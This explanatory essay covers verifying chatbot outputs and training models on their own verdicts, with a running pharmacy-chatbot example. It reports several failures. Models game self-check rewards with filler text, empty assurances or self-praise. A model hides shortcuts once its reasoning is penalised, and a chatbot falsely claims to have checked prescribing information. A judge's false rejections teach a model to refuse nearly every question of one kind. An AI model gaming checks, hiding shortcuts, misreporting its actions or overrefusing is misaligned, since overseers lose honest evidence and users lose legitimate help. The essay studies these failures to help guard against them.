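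Programs usually cost the least per reply, but they check only what someone has written into them. A proof checker such as Lean can determine with near certainty whether a mathematical proof is valid, provided the theorem and proof are in its formal language. If the developers state the wrong theorem, Lean can still accept a valid proof of it. Similarly, a dose limit in a pharmacy's program won't catch a dangerous combination of drugs.

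Human judgment is the right signal for deciding what the standard should be, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed about appropriate boundaries. Once people have settled a rule, they need to review only the replies it doesn't cover.

Checking the ibuprofen reply requires several of these signals: a leaflet, a log and a lawyer's advice. The developers should give the chatbot the specific evidence, for instance by quoting the leaflet's warning, and then rerun every check on the redraft, because a correction for accuracy could remove the referral to a pharmacist.

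### Strong generators and strong verifiers

When the outside signal is another model, its strength relative to the generator matters. Song and colleagues varied the two separately within the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 families. The generation-verification gap grew when the same generator was paired with a verifier trained with more computation, and shrank when the same verifier was paired with a stronger generator. Using a small model to check a larger one sometimes did not help.

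Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. The gap may also be smaller partly because a stronger generator leaves fewer errors for a filter to remove. Song and colleagues didn't work out when a large verifier is worth the extra compute.

For a developer who already uses the strongest available model, the best checker may be a comparably strong model from another family. Lu and colleagues found that as models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own answers but more useful for checking those of other families. They suggest that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training to reason can sharpen this preference. The preference makes it harder for a model to spot its own errors, but can help it catch mistakes by a model that reasons differently.

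### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model adds little if it is wrong about the same replies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

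effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together.

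This makes panels look somewhat worse than they are, because a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups for labelling product data were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel did better than any of its members.

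More capable judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses on a general benchmark (RewardBench) and a safety benchmark (PKU-SafeRLHF). The frontier panel in the table consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel adds three Gemini models and five small open models to these.

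| Panel | Effective votes, general | Majority accuracy, general | Effective votes, safety | Majority accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three frontier models | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general benchmark, the three frontier judges all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. They still formed the most accurate panel in the table, so a developer shouldn't choose judges by independence alone. On safety, the mixed panel scored highest, but with only 300 pairs its lead could be due to chance.

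Faulty reference labels could account for some of the shared errors, because a wrong label makes every accurate judge look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their open models. That test is less reassuring for judges that are right 92% of the time, since faulty labels could cause a larger share of their few apparent errors.

The pattern extends beyond judging pairs of responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a much larger set of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to share their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of them, at least one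 model answered correctly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the average correlation between three models' forecasting errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Before adding a second verifier, developers should measure how many violations it catches that the first one misses. It could have excellent overall recall and still catch almost none of these.

### Combining weak verifiers

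A simple vote gives every verifier equal weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which gives more weight to verifiers it estimates to be accurate. It estimates accuracy mostly without labels, from how often verifiers agree.

Suppose a share p of answers is correct, and verifier i accepts a share a_i of the correct answers and b_i of the wrong ones. If two verifiers, i and j, make unrelated mistakes, then

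P(both accept) = p × a_i × a_j + (1 − p) × b_i × b_j

Weaver measures how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer, and it estimates p from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. It then estimates how often each verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, choosing the rates that best fit all the pairs. A verifier has more influence on the final score when its two rates are far apart.

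Weaver used 33 verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. Across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, it chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average. Choosing Llama's most common answer gave 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

Kohli, by contrast, found that weighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to their shared errors. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges had similar error rates, from 28% to 36%, so favouring some over others could help only a little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

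Weaver's main weakness is its assumption that verifiers make unrelated mistakes. If several wrongly accept the same kind of answer, their agreement can make them look accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. One refinement groups questions by how often the generator answers them correctly, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

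Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate their combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking. All the tests used questions with a correct answer, so they don't show that the method would work for tone, contested harms or honesty.

### Deciding which outputs experts should see

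Even a mediocre self-check can make good use of experts' time. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 200 of them violate a norm. A self-check with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 120 of the violations and 490 of the 9,800 compliant replies. If experts make no mistakes, they will find 120 violations by reviewing all 610 flagged replies. They would find about 12 by reviewing 610 replies chosen at random.

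The other 80 violations are among the 9,390 replies that pass. A random audit of 200 of these replies would find about two violations on average, with an 18% chance of finding none. Finding none would still be compatible with as many as 140 violations among the replies that passed. An audit of this size can reveal that a check is failing badly, but it can't remove most of the violations the check missed.

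Developers could run a second verifier on the replies that pass. If it also had 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would catch 48 of the 80 remaining violations and send the experts 514 more replies, 466 of them false alarms. If the two verifiers missed many of the same violations, the second might catch only 20, with just as many false alarms. In that case, the experts would review about 24 replies for each violation they found, compared with about five in the first round.

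The subject of a reply may be a better guide. Suppose replies about medicines make up a tenth of the replies that pass the self-check but contain half of the missed violations. Developers who audited 200 of these replies would find eight or nine violations. They would still need a smaller random sample of replies on other subjects, because the self-check may be missing a kind of violation that nobody has thought to look for.

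## Training a model on its own verdicts

Filters and expert reviews remove faulty replies, but the model goes on writing them. To change that, developers can train the model on its own verdicts in a loop:

1. The model writes several replies to each prompt.
2. The same model, prompted as a verifier, scores them.
3. The developers update the model so that it writes more replies like those that scored well, then repeat the process.

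Developers can use the scores to update the model in two ways. In rejection sampling, they discard replies that score below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as a reward. A common version subtracts the average score of the replies to the same prompt, so training makes a reply more likely only if it scores above that average.

Song and colleagues give a simple bound on what one round achieves:

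improvement in quality ≥ generation-verification gap − copying error

The gap is the gain in quality from filtering. The copying error is the largest difference in quality between the retrained model's replies and the filtered replies. If the model copies the filtered replies perfectly, its own replies will be equally good.

When a verifier is used only to filter replies, a fault it misses does limited damage because the model writes it no more often than before, but training on the verifier's verdicts can make the fault common. Suppose 2% of a pharmacy chatbot's replies falsely claim to have checked the prescribing information. The verifier always accepts the claim and passes these replies, but it passes only 90% of the others. After one round of filtering, 2.2% of the remaining replies contain the false claim. If the developers retrain the model to match the filtered replies and repeat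 the process, the share reaches 14% after 20 rounds and 80% after 50. Reinforcement learning often involves hundreds of updates, though each may change the model less than one of these rounds does.

Training also passes on a judge's false alarms. In Yue's experiment, a judge's wrong rejections taught a model to refuse nearly every question of one kind. Scores can diverge from quality even without retraining. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a case in which one model repeatedly judged another's outputs, and the scores kept rising while true quality fell.

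### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems, then reasoned about each solution and judged it right or wrong. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On harder competition problems, it took about four rounds. When the smallest model judged solutions by choosing a label without reasoning, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

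Some of the two smaller models' improvement after the first round came from learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judging. Their scores were higher than filtering could explain. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training could mistake this improvement for better mathematics.

The gap can be zero while some answers are still wrong, because the model may now give the same answer every time, or the verifier may be unable to tell the remaining right and wrong answers apart. A developer who trained the model to that point would gain almost nothing from then using the same check as a filter.

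The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of k answers was correct. Over successive rounds, this share rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems over many attempts. For example, a model that answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 50 attempts. If training favours a common wrong answer and cuts that 5% to 0.5%, the chance falls to 22%. A system that redrafts until a reply passes would then be less likely to produce a good one.

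To find the cause, the researchers repeated the smallest model's training with other verifiers. The variety of its solutions didn't shrink when they were filtered using the correct answers, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model was the verifier, because on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. The verifier's mistakes therefore caused the loss, and using a stronger verifier didn't prevent it.

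### Majority agreement as the reward

Agreement among a model's answers can replace its own verdicts as the training signal. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. The updated model's most common answers then determined the rewards for the next problems.

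At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on unseen competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which contained about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on the correct answers eventually reached.

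The reward jumped as accuracy fell, so it did not reveal the collapse. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier training sets led to a similar collapse.

The model's word probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model just as accuracy began to fall. Developers can track this divergence without labels, but Shafayat and colleagues did not test it as a rule for when to stop training.

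Two changes to the training did help. In one, the researchers took a single vote among the original model's answers to each problem and used the winning answers as fixed labels. Training on these labels was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. In the other, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which held off the collapse for three passes through the data. They could identify easy problems without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how strongly the model's answers agreed.

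### Learning to get a "yes"

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used an explicit self-check as the reward. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer a school mathematics problem, then prompted it with its solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes".

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking that of a model trained on the correct answers. Some of the rise may again be due to format, because the scoring program read only answers inside a particular marker.

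When Rentschler and Roberts continued training the model long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer excessively, and others included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers suggest that these phrases exploited the verifier's tendency to agree.

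*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem in training models to predict what a computer environment will return. A model can learn to insert praise for its own prediction, which raises the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. To counter this, the developers had a rule-based program determine part of the reward, because praise can't influence such a program.

Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the verdicts of a panel made up of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the panel approved.

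Freezing a Qwen3 verifier also made little difference compared with letting it change during training, and accuracy eventually declined under two frozen verifiers from other families. This seems to conflict with the stability that Shafayat and colleagues got from fixed labels. A likely explanation is that a stored answer stays the same however the model writes its solution, so empty assurances earn no reward. A frozen verifier still scores each new solution, and the wording can cause it to score incorrectly.

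### Rubrics when there is no answer key

Developers can't store one correct answer for courtesy or good prose, so they often use a rubric as the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first showed how this can fail by training Qwen3-4B to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The rubric score climbed almost to its maximum, but GPT-5.2's comparisons with the original model's stories showed no consistent improvement.

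In their own method, the verifier is a frozen copy of the original model. It compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 updates, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one carries half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each of the earlier four counts for 12.5%. The reward therefore changes before the model has learned to exploit any one criterion too far.

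The model kept improving past 1,000 updates. GPT-5.2 rated its stories better than the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. People preferred them 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence because no model did the judging. On a second writing benchmark, the two training methods scored 80.9 and 80.3, compared with 77.0 for the original model, but the fixed rubric reduced the variety of the outputs more. The new method also improved answers to health questions on HealthBench by 14.6%, more than training with a separate rubric for each question did.

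Comparing replies in pairs suits qualities that come in degrees. It is riskier for judging safety, because one reply wins even if all of them are dangerous. If eight drafts all tell a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen, the most careful-sounding one earns the highest reward. Developers would need to combine the comparisons with a pass/fail requirement.

The rewards can also change as faults appear during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counselling and creative writing with a separate reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They then had a language model periodically read the training outputs and write penalties for faults that the reward model seemed to encourage.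 A judge applied the penalties to every output. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results.

A verifier can also learn to exploit the reward it is trained on. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model when its critiques covered the points in human critiques. Because the reward measured only recall, the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalizes false alarms, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. They then told the program that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

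### Constitutional AI with a small model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the 52-billion-parameter one in the original work. Only the first of the two training stages used Llama's own judgement. In that stage, Llama trained on 10,000 conversations that ended in its own revised replies. In the second, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two replies, and Llama trained on about 5,000 of these choices.

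The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of about 40%. Helpfulness, scored out of 10 on a benchmark, fell by just under 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss was in the second turn of a conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first turn.

The trained model also showed signs of collapse. It sometimes ended a reply by repeating a polite closing sentence many times. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. The critiques covered only harm, so the emojis stayed in the training data. A model that checks its outputs against one norm can therefore still learn to violate another.

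Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it tested one model and did not repeat the training with the emojis removed. Cleaning the revisions might have been enough for that model to improve. Developers can use a program to check revisions for repeated characters and sentences, and should have someone read a sample before training on them.

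### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A check may read a model's written reasoning as well as its reply. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

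Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. If the features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

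A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The same could happen with a self-check. Suppose a verifier lowers the pharmacy chatbot's reward whenever its reasoning admits that it hasn't opened the prescribing information. The chatbot could increase its reward by opening the document, or by no longer admitting that it hadn't. In the second case, the developers would lose some of their best evidence about its honesty. It is safer to compare the reply with the log and leave the reasoning out of the reward.

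Leaving a model's reasoning unscored may not fully protect it from the effects of training. Baldo and colleagues found that habits rewarded in replies also spread to the model's reasoning, which their reward model did not explicitly score. Developers should therefore test whether the reasoning still reveals known shortcuts as training continues.

Training could also change what a model aims for, so that it tries to please its grader even when this conflicts with the task. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this. At several stages of reinforcement learning, researchers teach the model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user, likes, then compare whom the model tries to please. vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect, so the result may depend on the model or its training.

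### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | The standard changing along with the model | The model learns to exploit the verifier's constant weaknesses |
| Fresh human labels | Rewards drifting away from what people want | The labels cover too few cases, or the labellers miss the same faults |
| Separate rewards | A penalty for one output teaching the model to hide evidence in another | Habits spread between outputs anyway |
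| Held-out checks | Developers mistaking a rising reward for real improvement | The check detects a fault without correcting it |

A fixed verifier takes little compute and makes results easier to compare over time, but the evidence that it works on its own is weak. Motwani and colleagues got good results with one, but they also kept changing the criteria. Fixed labels are safer than a fixed verifier when a question has one correct answer, although any wrong labels stay wrong throughout training.

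A few trusted labels can help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the verifier's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable during long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

This may be harder for harm or tone. The correct answer to a mathematics problem can be used to check every solution the model writes, but a person's verdict on one reply doesn't establish whether the next is curt or dangerous. People would have to label new replies as training changes what the model writes. A pharmacist's written requirements would reduce this work, because each one applies to many replies.

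Separate rewards are most useful when developers want a model to report its own faults. OpenAI's confessions use them, so admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer. The separation doesn't improve the main answer, which still needs a sound reward.

Of the four, only a held-out check can show whether the others are working. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. The model was then close to its best on the other test sets too. If the model answered each of 174 problems once and got half of them right, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the check could reveal a collapse but not a slow decline.

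The held-out check should use different evidence from the reward, because a second model that reads the same replies may be misled by the same phrases, as the panel of judges was. Developers can also train on the held-out check indirectly, by adjusting the rewards after every poor result and keeping whichever version scores best. To avoid this, they need another set of labelled replies, used only once, for the final assessment.

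The pharmacy chatbot's developers could reward courtesy using a frozen verifier and requirements that change during training, and use a program to enforce the word limit. They could base the reward for drug advice on the pharmacist's requirements and current leaflets, and check claims about the chatbot's actions against the log. Every hundred updates, pharmacists and customers could rate a new sample of replies without seeing the verifier's scores. If the reward keeps rising while their ratings fall, the developers should stop training, return to an earlier version of the model, and read the highest-scoring replies to find out what the verifier has been rewarding.
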